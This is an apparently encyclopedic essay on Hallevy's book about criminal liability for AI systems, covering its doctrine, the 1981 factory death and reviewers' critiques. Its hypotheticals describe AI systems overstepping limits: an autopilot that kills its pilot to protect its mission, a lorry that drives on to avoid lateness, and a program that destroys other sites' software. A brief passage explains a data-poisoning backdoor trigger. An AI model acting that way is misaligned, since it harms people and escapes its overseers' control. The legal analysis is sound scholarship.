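# Gabriel Hallevy's "Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems" (2015)

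## From the 2010 articles to the 2015 book

*Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) is an academic book by Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, about who should be criminally liable when an AI system is involved in an offence. The candidates are the programmer, the manufacturer, the user and perhaps the system itself. Hallevy argues that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay the same, they inevitably lead to criminal liability for AI systems, odd as that result may be.

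Hallevy, born in 1973, took his doctorate at the University of Haifa and became a full professor at Ono Academic College in 2013. He has written mostly about general doctrine, in long Hebrew treatises on criminal law, evidence and procedure, and in English books on derivative liability, sentencing and insanity. His work on AI applies that doctrine to AI systems as a new kind of defendant.

### The parts of a crime

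Most legal systems divide an offence into two parts. The external element (*actus reus*) consists of what someone did, the circumstances in which they did it and, for some offences, a result of that conduct. Murder requires an act, a victim who is a living human being, and a death caused by the act. Perjury requires no result, since a witness who lies under oath commits it even if nobody believes the lie.

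The fault element (*mens rea*) is the mental part of an offence, and it must be present at the same time as the external element. If a driver kills a neighbour by pure accident and is delighted on recognising the body, the driver is not a murderer, because the wish for the death came too late.

Hallevy sorts fault into three grades. General intent, the highest, consists of awareness and, for some offences, will. A driver who sees a pedestrian on the crossing and keeps going has awareness, and also has will if they want to hit the pedestrian. (Common-law writers often use "general intent" more narrowly.) A person is negligent if they are unaware of a fact they were capable of being aware of, and a reasonable person could and should have been aware of it. An example is a driver who doesn't see the pedestrian because they are looking at their phone. Under strict liability, the prosecution need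 not prove awareness or negligence. Many countries treat speeding this way, so a broken speedometer is no defence there.

Derivative liability covers people who plan or commit an offence with or through others. A court can convict an accomplice who keeps watch outside a bank but never touches the money, and an inciter who talked the robbers into it, even from another city. Conspirators can be guilty of their plan alone. The category matters for AI because, in Hallevy's account, an AI system could be a perpetrator, an accomplice or a mere instrument used by someone else.

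### The articles and the two books

Hallevy first published on the subject in American law journals in 2010. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, published in the *Akron Intellectual Property Journal*, examines whether the growing intelligence of AI entities subjects them to "legal social control as any other legal entity". Hallevy defines an AI entity and then proposes three models of liability: one for people who use the machine as an instrument, one for people who should have foreseen what it would do, and one for the machine itself.

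A shorter note for a Syracuse University law journal, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, asks more bluntly whether society can impose criminal liability on robots. Hallevy argues there that robots did not differ significantly from screwdrivers, cars or telephones as long as they were mere tools, and that the trouble began when they became thinking machines. Hallevy traces most public fear of them to the belief that they are not subject to the law, especially criminal law. The note also contains the three models. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, later published a commentary that took the models from the note and applied them to a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The commentary considers the user, the software company, the manufacturer, a hacker and the car itself as possible defendants.

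Hallevy then published an article on unmanned vehicles in the Australian *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. Its subtitle, "Subordination to Criminal Law under the Modern Concept of Criminal Liability", shows that he was applying the same general doctrine to one class of machine.

The early articles were written for lawyers. In the preface to the 2015 book, Hallevy describes their main idea as being that criminal law should adapt to what technology has become and is not supposed to change it. Each article drew dozens of comments, and Hallevy decided it was time for a "narrow generalization".

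The University Press of New England and Northeastern University Press published *When Robots Kill* in 2013. Hallevy wanted it to reach readers outside law faculties. According to the later preface, it covered only homicides committed directly by tangible robots running AI software, and left out derivative liability. The bookselling site AbeBooks describes the book more broadly, as offering a "general and legally sophisticated theory" of criminal liability for AI and robotics.

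The 2015 monograph removes each of those limits. It covers all types of advanced AI system, with or without a body, including those still being planned. It also covers every type of offence and every mode of liability, derivative as well as direct. The back cover's examples include an unmanned vehicle in a road accident, a surgical system that makes an error and a trading algorithm involved in fraud. The 2013 book would have excluded the algorithm both because it has no body and because it kills nobody. By including derivative liability, the monograph also returns to a subject Hallevy addressed in 2010, when two of his three models dealt with people who act through a machine or whose dealings with it lead to an offence they did not plan.

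The 2015 book covers a wider subject than the 2010 articles but is intended for a narrower readership. Hallevy calls it an "academic professional textbook" and concedes that it may not suit a wide public. Its theory is not specific to any country and is based, in Hallevy's words, on "the current criminal law in most modern legal systems". That is a large claim, given how much those systems differ in detail.

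The book's six chapters roughly follow the order in which a court would work through a case. Chapter 1 introduces AI technology and the history of what Hallevy calls technological delinquency. Chapter 2 sets out the basic requirements of criminal liability and includes a section on legal entities, such as companies. Chapter 3 deals with the external element. Chapter 4, on the fault element, is by far the longest, at 80 of the book's 229 pages of text, and covers general intent, negligence and strict liability in turn. Chapter 5 is about "negative fault elements", meaning defences. Chapter 6 discusses how a court might punish an AI system.

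Hallevy is more guarded than the subject might suggest. In the preface, Hallevy grants twice that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, adding "at least yet" the second time. The book claims only that if the law keeps its definitions, the "odd consequence" follows. A legislature that dislikes the consequence could accept every step of Hallevy's reasoning and change the definitions.

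### The factory death of 1981

Hallevy opens the Akron article with a death in a Japanese factory, and tells the story again in *When Robots Kill*. In his account, a robot mistook a worker for "a threat to its mission", worked out that shoving him against a neighbouring machine would remove the danger most efficiently, and did so. Ten years after the book came out, Schneier and Ottenheimer repeated the story in *The Atlantic*, relying on Hallevy, in *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023). IFLScience also quotes it in *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago*, but says Hallevy explains the death "sensationally".

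The worker was Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance man at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, who died on 4 July 1981 while checking a malfunctioning robot. Accounts agree that he had gone inside the robot's safety barrier and that its arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine, but they differ on why the arm moved. According to Zyga (2009), in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, he had failed to switch the robot off completely; according to IFLScience, he switched it on by accident after jumping the fence. Other workers could not stop the machine because they did not know how to operate it. The local labour standards bureau investigated and attributed the death to workers' unfamiliarity with the robots and to inadequate regulation of the machines. The plant then removed the robot and put man-high fences around the two that remained.

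Safety engineers' accounts of such accidents from the time are more useful than the newspaper versions because they describe the mechanism. Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982) describe a case that closely resembles Urada's in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a technical note from the Japanese Labour Ministry's industrial safety institute, though they name neither the victim nor the plant. A worker noticed a fault in a machine that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, adjusted the machine by hand, and switched the link back on. The robot, which had been idle behind him, then extended its arm fully and crushed him against the machine.

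Kawaguchi and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other casualties they examined. Someone steps within reach of a robot that is standing still and looks off but is only waiting to be triggered. Without the person noticing, an operator presses the start button, a moving part trips a limit switch, or the next machine on the line sends a signal, and the robot restarts.

American government researchers gave a similar account. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, summarised four Japanese deaths, again without names. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. They compared these with an American death of 1984 and found that in all five the robot had struck the victim from behind and pushed or crushed him against other equipment. In the American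 case the robot stalled with the man pinned against a steel post and kept pressing on his chest, because its program was still driving it along its path. This partly explains Hallevy's version, since an arm that pushes a man into a machine and keeps pressing can look as though it means to, when he is only in the way of its programmed path.

On this evidence, the robot did not decide anything. To judge a worker a threat, it would first have had to detect the worker, and Kawaguchi and colleagues described robots that detect people and respond safely as something engineers had yet to achieve. Japanese industrial terminology included a class of "intelligent robots", which determine their own actions by sensing and recognition, but neither group of researchers describes any of the fatal machines in those terms.

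The victims were not always at fault. In 1985, the International Labour Organization cited the 1981 death and blamed most robot accidents on human error, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed about half of the near-misses in one survey to faults in the robots. In 1987, a Labour Ministry official told reporters that six of Japan's ten robot deaths had involved unexpected movements, such as a turn to the left instead of the right, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. A robot that turns the wrong way has malfunctioned without forming any view about the person in front of it.

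Hallevy's legal argument does not need the story, since an invented example would serve just as well. But the story describes a machine that perceives a man, classes him as a threat and picks the best way to be rid of him. Such a machine already has something very like awareness and will, the ingredients of general intent. The real case involved only a robot's movement and a death, which belong to the external element. The hard part of Hallevy's case is whether any machine can have awareness and will, and the anecdote makes that look settled from the first page.

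### How reviewers took the 2013 book

*When Robots Kill* got more attention than most books on criminal doctrine. In the preface to the 2015 book, Hallevy reports that readers found the earlier book innovative and that the *Washington Post*, the *Boston Globe* and the *Chronicle Review* reviewed it.

Beato's review, *Roombas in the big house?*, begins with an older death than Urada's. In 1979, at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, a one-ton robot rolled up behind a worker named Robert Williams and struck his head. Its sensors could "see" some parts of the storage system but apparently not people. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton Industries, to pay Williams's family $10 million, while the robot, Beato supposes, "got off scot-free". Beato finds no malice or even recklessness in any account of the accident, but still accepts Hallevy's premise that as AI systems become more common and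 more autonomous, "some robots are going to commit crimes". Beato's next example is a shopping bot that two Swiss artists had supplied with a $100 budget. Software like this fell outside the scope of *When Robots Kill*, which was limited to tangible robots and homicide, but is within the scope of the 2015 monograph.

The sharper criticism came from Charney, a legal reviewer. In *When Robots Kill*, Charney credits Hallevy with being the first to set out how existing criminal law could apply to AI, and reads the book as arguing that it should, a firmer position than the conditional one in the 2015 preface. The review describes Hallevy applying subjective fault, negligence and strict liability to AI, which shows that much of the later theory was already in place. The monograph is therefore new mainly in its scope.

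Charney had two complaints. The first is that Hallevy never states the minimum capabilities an AI system needs to count as an agent rather than a tool. The machines that qualify are labelled "strong AI", and readers have to piece together what that means. The second is that Hallevy writes as though the framework fitted existing technology, when in Charney's judgement the AI of the time fell well short of the awareness and volition that Hallevy's own standard demands. Charney adds that even negligence and strict liability, as Hallevy presents them, require an offender capable of awareness, so a prosecutor could not avoid the problem by charging a lesser offence. The factory story, in which a hydraulic arm from 1981 is credited with threat assessment, illustrates the second complaint well.

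*The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (Hallevy, 2019), a paper on SSRN, again presents the three models from 2010 and explains how they work in combination. It still offers them as solutions "within the current definitions of criminal law".

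## How the book tests an AI system against the elements of an offence

Hallevy's case for convicting a machine is short enough to set out in three lines.

1. An entity is criminally liable if it fulfils the external element and the fault element of an offence. It needs no other quality.
2. Some AI systems can fulfil both elements.
3. So some AI systems can be criminally liable, unless legislators change the definitions.

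Hallevy states the opening premise most plainly in his 2010 Akron article (translated into Turkish by Müslüm Fincan as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu*, 2018). Humans, corporations and AI entities all face the same two requirements, one for conduct and one for mental state, and their other abilities are irrelevant. A spider can move but cannot form a guilty mind, so its bite is no crime. A parrot can repeat an insult but cannot meet the mental requirement for defamation. According to Giannini's doctoral thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy repeats the idea on page 25 of the 2015 book, arguing that an offender needs only the human skills that match the law's requirements.

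On this view, liability does not require morality either. A prosecutor does not have to prove that a thief has a conscience. Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, give the example of a "partial psychopath", who knows what the law forbids and can reason about their own interests but has no moral motivation to obey. The law generally holds such people responsible. Some scholars object that it is unfair to punish people who cannot grasp why their acts are wrong. Lagioia and Sartor reply that this concern is about fundamental rights, which few people think machines have.

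Hallevy also draws an analogy with companies, which courts already convict even though they have neither bodies nor feelings. In the Akron article, he recalled that people once feared the power of companies to commit offences, and that this fear shrank considerably once companies became subject to the law. He saw "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting an AI entity. He accepted that the analogy implies rights as well as duties. In an email quoted in Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015), he described certain basic rights as part of the "deal" for companies, which can sue people, other companies and even their own shareholders.

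Hallevy's analogy with corporate liability shows that a legal system can prosecute something other than a human being, but it does not help him show that a machine can be aware of anything. Companies act through humans, as Lagioia and Sartor point out, and when a court finds that a company knew something, it usually means that a director or an employee knew it. An AI system acting alone has no such person whose knowledge could be attributed to it.

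Legislators wrote the elements of offences to sort the guilty from the innocent among people, who were already suitable subjects of blame. A machine might fulfil every element and still be something that there is no point in blaming. Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, supports criminal liability only for robots that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate their reasons, since labelling such a robot a criminal can serve the law's function of censuring wrongdoing. Hallevy sets no such condition, and considers which purposes of punishment suit a machine only in the last chapter, after finding the machine liable. That order would be a serious weakness in a case for prosecuting robots. It matters less for the conditional claim in the 2015 preface, which leaves legislators free to change the definitions.

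### Act, omission and causation

Lawyers have traditionally defined a criminal act as a willed bodily movement. Hallevy excludes the will, and anything else mental, from the external element. Giannini reports that on page 61 he calls the will a "mongrel requirement" that belongs to the past. He defines an act as any material performance that shows itself in the outside world, whoever or whatever performs it, so even the simplest machines can act. The robot arm that killed Kenji Urada performed an act in this sense, and so does a lift door that closes on someone's hand.

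This view has some merit. Lagioia and Sartor take a similar one, and note that the law already punishes things that are hardly movements, such as possessing a firearm. They also think a sleepwalker who hits someone has fulfilled the external element. The sleepwalker escapes conviction because the link between mind and behaviour is missing.

Still, Giannini calls this position far from dominant, at least in Western criminal law. He quotes the legal scholar J. Keiler for the usual view that conduct must lie within a person's control and reflect them as a rational agent. Keiler argues that without control there is no conduct for criminal law to judge, so the question of fault never arises.

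For serious offences the disagreement changes little, because someone having a seizure is not aware of what they are doing and would be acquitted for lack of fault anyway. It matters under strict liability, where the prosecution does not have to prove fault. Suppose a driver has a first, unforeseeable seizure and the car runs a red light. If conduct requires control, the driver has done nothing criminal, but on Hallevy's definition the driver has performed the act and needs a defence. A malfunctioning machine is in a similar position, except that nobody has settled what "control" would mean for it. Giannini raises the possibility of a new concept of willed conduct that fits the way AI systems work, much as some legal systems devised one for companies.

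Hallevy treats omissions in the same way as acts, so a hospital monitor's failure to sound its alarm is an outward fact just as a movement would be. But criminal law usually punishes an omission only if the offender had a duty to act, and engineering cannot give a machine that duty. A nurse has a duty because the law and an employment contract impose it, but the monitor has one only if the law already applies to machines, which is what Hallevy set out to show.

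Hallevy uses the "but-for" test for causation (p. 66). Under this test, conduct causes a result if the result would not have happened without it. If a cyclist would be alive had a driverless car not turned left, the turn caused the death. A machine's conduct easily meets this test, but so do remote causes such as the decision to build the road. Most legal systems therefore add a further requirement to exclude them.

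*AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, a survey of the scholarly debate, lists causation among the key difficulties. Giannini's thesis discusses two reasons for this, the "many hands" that contribute to a single system and the "black box" that hides how it reached its output. Both hinder the search for a guilty human more than they hinder a case against the machine, whose part in an accident is often clear.

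### Awareness

The fault element is harder because it requires the machine to have something like a mind. Hallevy splits awareness into two steps. An offender first takes in factual data through the senses, then forms a general picture from the data and uses it.

Hallevy illustrates awareness with a robot guard on pages 89 and 90. The robot scans its surroundings, and when it detects a movement or sound it calls out "Who is there?" It then compares the intruder's appearance, voice and answer with its memory. A human guard does much the same, but the robot can collect and analyse more data and never falls asleep. Hallevy concludes that AI systems meet the awareness requirement much better than people do.

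Lagioia and Sartor set a slightly harder test and reach a similar answer. They use Mica Endsley's idea of "situation awareness", which adds a third step, projecting what will happen next. A chess computer, for example, perceives the position, interprets it and works out the likely replies to each move. Lagioia and Sartor accept that machines and people process information differently, but they think both perform the same function.

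Whether that is enough depends on what the law means by awareness. The robot guard is aware if awareness means having usable information about the facts, but if it means having some experience of noticing the intruder, the example doesn't show whether the guard is aware. Courts have rarely had to choose between these meanings because human defendants normally have both the information and the experience.

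A more practical problem is that criminal law requires awareness of particular facts. A thief, for example, must know that the thing belongs to someone else. The guard has compared a face with a list and found no match, but it is unclear whether this amounts to knowing that the person has no right to be there. That probably depends on what else the system can do with the result, such as recognising that a firefighter answering an alarm is an exception.

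### From foresight to will

For some offences the prosecution must also prove that the offender wanted the result. Will is harder to prove than awareness because it concerns the future and need not be realistic. In Hallevy's example, a person may intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Courts therefore use a substitute, the foreseeability rule. If someone acts with awareness and foresees a result as highly probable, the court presumes that they intended it.

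On pages 96 to 98, Hallevy applies the rule to machines. An AI system can calculate that a move will very probably win a chess game, or that an action will very probably kill someone, and choose to go ahead. A court could then presume that the system intended the result.

In an invented example, a driverless lorry's program awards 100 points for arriving on time and 60 for arriving late, and neither adds nor deducts points for hitting pedestrians. The lorry detects a man in the road. It calculates a 97% chance of killing him if it keeps going and a 1% chance if it brakes, which would make it late. It keeps going because arriving on time scores more, and kills him. A court applying the rule would presume that the lorry intended to kill him, because it detected him, rated his death as highly probable and kept going anyway. If it had calculated a 30% chance of killing him, the court would not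 presume intent.

The lorry probably did not intend the man's death in the ordinary sense. It would have made the same choice if he had not been in the road, and it would not have swerved after him if he had jumped clear. Lagioia and Sartor distinguish intending a result in the strict sense from predicting it as a side effect, as a terrorist does who blows up a building and expects people to die. Many legal systems treat that terrorist as intending the deaths, and in those systems Hallevy's argument also works for the lorry, but it does not work for offences that require a real purpose. Burglary, for example, in many places means entering a building in order to commit a crime inside, so merely predicting a crime there is not enough.

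Everybody accepts that people have wishes, and the presumption lets a court infer a human defendant's wish that it cannot see. But a court cannot use the presumption to settle whether a machine has wishes at all, which is the point in dispute.

The lorry's "intent" also depends on the penalty an engineer chose for killing someone. If that penalty were 1,000 points, driving on would score an average of 100 − 970 = −870 and braking 60 − 10 = 50, so the lorry would brake.

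Lagioia and Sartor give a better account of machine intention. They use the belief-desire-intention model, a design for software agents that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. Such an agent stores beliefs, goals and a library of plans, and its intention is the plan it has selected and committed to. If a user gives a bot 15 minutes to find the lowest price for a song, then when the time is up the bot has a belief about which seller is cheapest and an intention to buy from that seller. An expert could find both inside the bot. In the lorry's case, an expert using this method would find a plan to arrive on time and a belief that a man would die.

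Many AI systems do not keep their plans in a labelled store. Lagioia and Sartor concede that the relevant state of a deep neural network may be impossible to recover or read, and that a system's reports about its reasons may be false. They then fall back on the foreseeability rule, as Hallevy does.

### Negligence and strict liability

On page 124, according to Giannini, Hallevy turns the definition of negligence into three questions, which a court would answer with a computer scientist's help:

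- Was the AI system unaware of the fact?
- Does it have the general capability to be aware of it?
- Could a reasonable person have been aware of it?

Hallevy gives the example of a medical system that learns from past cases. It misdiagnoses a patient, who receives the wrong treatment and dies. The court would examine the learning process that led to the mistake. If the disease was an ordinary one that the system had identified in hundreds of other patients, and a competent doctor would have spotted it, the system has committed negligent homicide.

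Negligence suits machines better than intent does, because the court compares performance with a standard and does not have to find that the machine wanted a result. But the three questions are looser than the definition, because the last one uses only "could" where the definition uses "could and should". A doctor could detect almost any illness given unlimited tests, but what a doctor should detect depends on time, cost and the profession's expectations. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a system that outperforms doctors on rare diseases but misses a common one. The questions are also harsh on statistical systems. If a system gets 99 routine cases right and the hundredth wrong, a court would have to answer yes to all three questions about the hundredth, however good the system's overall record.

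A driverless car might break the speed limit because its map is out of date. Even under strict liability, the prosecution must prove the external element, that the car was going too fast. According to *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, Charney's review of the 2013 book, Hallevy also requires the offender to be capable of awareness. Without that condition, a runaway shopping trolley could commit strict liability offences, because it performs acts and causes results under Hallevy's definition.

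Countries differ on whether the accused can rebut the charge. In Canada, since the Supreme Court's *Sault Ste. Marie* decision of 1978, defendants can escape strict liability by proving that they took all reasonable care. Offences that don't allow this defence are called absolute liability offences there. English courts often convict no matter how careful the defendant was. For the car, reasonable care might mean checking its map against roadside signs and slowing down when the two disagreed. Where the law doesn't allow this defence, the conviction would rest on the car's speed and its general capacity for awareness, regardless of what it had detected that day.

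### How capable the machine must be

All three grades of fault therefore require a capacity for awareness, but Hallevy, as Charney complains, never says how much is enough. The Akron article contains a possible test, though it would exclude almost nothing. Hallevy takes from the AI researcher Roger Schank a list of five attributes that people expect of an intelligent entity: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. Creativity here means only trying something else when the first attempt fails, as when an intelligent robot hits a window and then tries the door, whereas a fly keeps hitting the window. Hallevy adds that most AI entities have all five attributes by definition, and he goes on to say that only the two elements of the offence matter.

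The Akron article also supports Charney's complaint that Hallevy credits existing machines with too much. A footnote reports that in November 2009 IBM scientists and others announced an algorithm with a cat's capacity for thought. The researchers had simulated roughly as many neurons as a cat's cortex contains, which is far from reproducing a cat's thinking.

Today's AI agents weaken that complaint considerably. They can take a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps, run programs, read the results and try another approach when one fails. They gather information about their situation and choose actions for their expected effects, which is most of what Hallevy requires for awareness and will. *Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) describes AI systems' expanding "capacity for intentional action".

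The threshold is still missing, and its absence matters more now that real systems range from thermostats to agents of this kind. Greater ability also doesn't show that having and using information is the kind of awareness the law means. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) describe an advanced trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts, yet hold that the agent could lack the properties for criminal responsibility.

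### The bot that bought ecstasy

Lagioia and Sartor applied the elements to a real case, the Swiss artists' shopping bot with the $100 budget, called the Random Darknet Shopper. Starting in November 2014, it made one random purchase a week from a deep web marketplace. It bought fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills, all for an exhibition in Zurich. The public prosecutor's office in St. Gallen seized the bot and the drugs. Three months later the prosecutor returned the bot and dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions raised by the artwork justified showing the drugs.

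The bot met the external element because it made the purchase itself and the offence requires no further result. The fault element is harder to establish because buying illegal drugs is an offence of intent. The bot picked items at random, so it did not select a plan to buy drugs, and it did not need to distinguish ecstasy from jeans.

Lagioia and Sartor then vary the case, and in some versions the bot has the awareness and intention the offence requires. They conclude that even this bot is not criminally liable unless the law makes it a legal person, at least in the minimal sense that some legal rule imposes a duty on it and a sanction for breaking it. They also cite the principle of legality, under which there can be no crime or punishment without a law. Legislators had to create new offences for hacking and computer fraud, and Lagioia and Sartor think that punishing machines may also require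 new legislation.

Hallevy considers machine liability "inevitable" until someone changes the definitions, but Lagioia and Sartor argue that it cannot begin until someone changes the law. The history of corporate liability supports their view. Companies became defendants because legislators and judges decided that words like "person" should cover them. Without that decision, fulfilling the elements of an offence would not have been enough. Lagioia and Sartor do not recommend taking the same step for machines, and call it "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" in present circumstances.

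## Who is liable, what defences apply and how a machine would be punished

If Lagioia and Sartor's objection is right, it rules out only one of the three models of liability in Hallevy's Akron article. The other two make people criminally liable, and neither requires the machine to have a mind or a legal status.

### The three models of 2010

Perpetration-by-another treats the machine as an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal. Hallevy gives two examples. In one, a programmer places a robot in a factory and programs it to burn the building down at night, when nobody is there. In the other, a householder buys a servant robot that obeys its master's every order and tells it to attack any intruder. Neither human carries out the act, so neither has personally fulfilled the external element. The law therefore treats the robot's act as the human's own and finds the fault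 element in the human's mind. The programmer is guilty of arson and the householder of assault, just as if the householder had set a dog on the intruder.

Hallevy limits this model to old or simple machines, and to advanced ones whose advanced abilities the offender doesn't use. It doesn't fit a system that decides to commit an offence based on its own experience. Oddly, this means that someone who programs a simple robot to burn down a factory is an arsonist, while someone who tells a far more capable system to get rid of the factory and lets it choose the method may only be an inciter, because on Hallevy's view the system itself could be the arsonist. He accepts that humans and AI systems can be each other's accomplices and inciters.

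Natural-probable-consequence liability applies to people who did not plan the offence that happened. Hallevy's main example is an automatic pilot instructed to protect its mission. The human pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back. The system classes this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, perhaps by cutting off the air supply or firing the ejection seat. The example resembles the 1981 factory anecdote. In another example, a security program determines that the best way to detect online threats is to enter websites it classes as dangerous and destroy the software there. This is a computer offence, although the programmer never wanted it.

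Courts originally used this rule for accomplices. If two people plan a burglary and one of them beats up the owner, the other can be liable for the beating too, provided it was a natural and probable consequence of the plan. Hallevy extends the rule to programmers and users. The autopilot's programmer, who set no limit on taking human life, was negligent, so the most serious charge available is negligent homicide, in countries that have that offence. But if a programmer sends a robot to rob a bank, without programming it to kill, and it kills someone who resists, Hallevy would convict the programmer of the robbery and also of manslaughter or murder, even though those offences normally require knowledge or intent. He argues that people who set out to commit one crime create a greater danger than careless people do.

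That last step is harsh, and some legal systems have moved away from it. Legislators in California, whose case law Hallevy cites for the rule, abolished it for murder in 2018. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a close relative of it two years earlier, in *R v Jogee*. Hallevy says his theory rests on the current law of most modern legal systems, so changes like these could weaken it.

The remaining model is direct liability, where the machine itself is an offender because it fulfils both elements of the offence. Hallevy sees no obstacle to this except for offences that require an emotion, such as hate crimes, because machines don't have the emotion. He adds the machine's liability to that of any guilty human, so a programmer is no less liable because a robot took part. In theory, this answers the worry that blaming robots would let their makers off.

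### The rearrangement of 2015

The 2015 book keeps these ideas but organises them by grade of fault. Its table of contents has nine sections, covering direct, indirect and combined liability under each of general intent, negligence and strict liability. Direct liability is the system's own. Indirect liability corresponds most closely to a human using the system as a tool. Combined liability, where human and system may both be guilty, includes the natural-probable-consequence rule. The sections take up 18 pages for general intent and about five each for negligence and strict liability.

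The new arrangement is an improvement, because a human and a machine can contribute to the same death with different grades of fault. The 2010 models start from the human's role, which makes it easy to overlook what the machine was aware of. Under the nine sections, a court has to consider each defendant separately. Giannini still uses the three models to explain the book, and they are easier to remember.

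### One death and four programmers

The table applies Hallevy's scheme to his example of a diagnostic system whose mistake killed a patient (p. 134). Only the programmer's state of mind changes from row to row. The table assumes that the system was capable of negligence and was negligent, except where the programmer used it as a mere instrument. The insurance fraud in the last row is an invented variation.

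| The programmer | Programmer's liability | System's liability |
|---|---|---|
| wanted patients to die and built the system to kill them | Murder, through perpetration-by-another | None, as an innocent agent |
| was careless in building the system | Negligent homicide | Negligent homicide |
| did nothing wrong | None | Negligent homicide |
| built the system to defraud insurers by recommending needless treatment | Fraud, and the death as well if it was a probable consequence | Negligent homicide, unless it was an innocent agent |

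Hallevy himself answers the case of the murderous programmer. The careless programmer is a harder case, because the book's account of the natural-probable-consequence rule is not quite consistent. According to Giannini, Hallevy writes on page 119 that the rule is for "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event", which would cover the fraudster but not someone who was merely careless. Yet on page 134 Hallevy suggests that the same rule may apply to the programmer of the diagnostic system, who had planned no offence. Giannini follows the stricter version and leaves careless programmers to the ordinary law of negligence, though they would probably be convicted of the same offence either way.

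Whether the fraudster is liable for the patient's death depends largely on what the needless treatment was. Death was always a real possibility if it was major surgery, but hardly a probable consequence if the patient had a freak reaction to a course of vitamins. Where the rule does apply, the reasoning in the bank robbery example could make the fraudster guilty of murder, even if they only wanted the insurers' money.

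Direct liability makes the most difference when the programmer is faultless, because nobody would be convicted unless the machine was. In the other three cases there is already a human to convict, and convicting the system as well may not achieve much.

The programmer could also be a machine. In Giannini's example, system X programs system Y to break into a computer. Y does so, then intentionally uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit a series of frauds. Y is directly liable for what it did, and X is liable for Y's frauds as a probable consequence of the break-in. Hallevy's scheme allows such a chain to be any length, because it never requires a human at the start. This is tidy, but a conviction might accomplish little when every offender is a machine.

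### Defences

A defendant who fulfils every element of an offence may still have a defence. In chapter 5, Hallevy divides defences into *in personam* defences, such as insanity, which concern the offender's condition, and *in rem* defences, such as self-defence, which concern the situation in which the offender acted. The Akron article makes a similar distinction and argues that defences based on the situation can apply to machines unchanged, while those based on the offender need some adapting.

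Hallevy's example of a situational defence is a police robot that is ordered to make an unlawful arrest. If the order wasn't obviously illegal, whoever carried it out is not liable, and he thinks this applies equally to people and robots. He also lists self-defence, though extending it to robots would probably take more work than he suggests. A robot that injures someone to save itself from damage is protecting property, and the law generally allows much less force for that than for protecting a life. The defence would be stronger if the robot were protecting its owner.

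On defences based on the offender, Hallevy suggests that a system infected with a computer virus might plead intoxication, since the virus could affect it much as drink or drugs affect a person. He also asks whether a system could plead insanity if a malfunction had damaged its ability to analyse what its sensors detect. Giannini asks the same about data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading examples into the data a system learns from. The system might learn, for instance, that any picture with a small white box in it shows a dog, and then do something harmful when the attacker shows it a white box.

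Infancy is another possible defence. Hallevy points out that the law spares children partly because other institutions can deal with them, and he questions whether machines have any equivalent. He also thinks most AI algorithms can already distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden. Giannini finds infancy a better fit than insanity, since legal systems often leave young offenders to other branches of law while still punishing any adults involved. In Germany, for example, an accomplice of a child under 14 can be criminally liable even though the child cannot.

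A generous insanity defence would exempt machines from direct liability in many cases. When a machine harms someone, it has often malfunctioned, in which case it would have a defence, or it has worked as its makers intended, in which case they are the obvious defendants. That leaves systems that work properly but do something nobody planned, and even then it is hard to say whether a learning system that reached a terrible conclusion was working properly.

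### What punishment is for

Lawyers usually give four purposes for punishment. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, deterrence discourages crime by threatening a penalty, rehabilitation tries to reform the offender, and incapacitation takes away the opportunity to offend again. According to Giannini, Hallevy concludes on page 210 that retribution and deterrence are useless for machines, though still worthwhile for any humans who took part in the offence. The likely reason is that a machine neither suffers from a penalty nor fears one.

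He keeps the other two, rehabilitation and incapacitation. Rehabilitation could refine how a system learns, so that it makes better decisions in future. Incapacitation is a last resort for systems that have shown they cannot change through their own learning. A court might first order the diagnostic system retrained on the cases it got wrong, and have it shut down only if it kept killing patients.

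This is sensible, but it looks more like product safety than punishment. Regulators already make manufacturers recall faulty cars without a criminal conviction. A conviction would add public blame, but blame belongs mainly with retribution, which Hallevy has given up for machines. A successful insanity defence would also lead to much the same result as a conviction, since someone would repair the system in either case.

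### Death, prison and fines for software

In the Akron article, Hallevy adapts criminal sentences to AI systems by asking what a punishment essentially means for a human, how it would affect one of these systems, and which practical measure would have the same meaning for the system.

Hallevy looks for a machine equivalent of each human punishment. The death penalty takes a person's life. An AI system's "life" is its existence as an independent entity, with or without a body, so the equivalent is to delete the software that controls it. Prison takes away a person's freedom. Hallevy defines a system's freedom as doing its job, such as assisting in operations or working on a production line, so the equivalent is to put it out of use for a fixed period. Community service needs almost no adaptation, because a factory robot can work for the public as easily as for its owner. Fines are harder to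 adapt, since most AI systems have no money. Hallevy proposes that a system with its own property would pay in the ordinary way, and any other would do community service instead.

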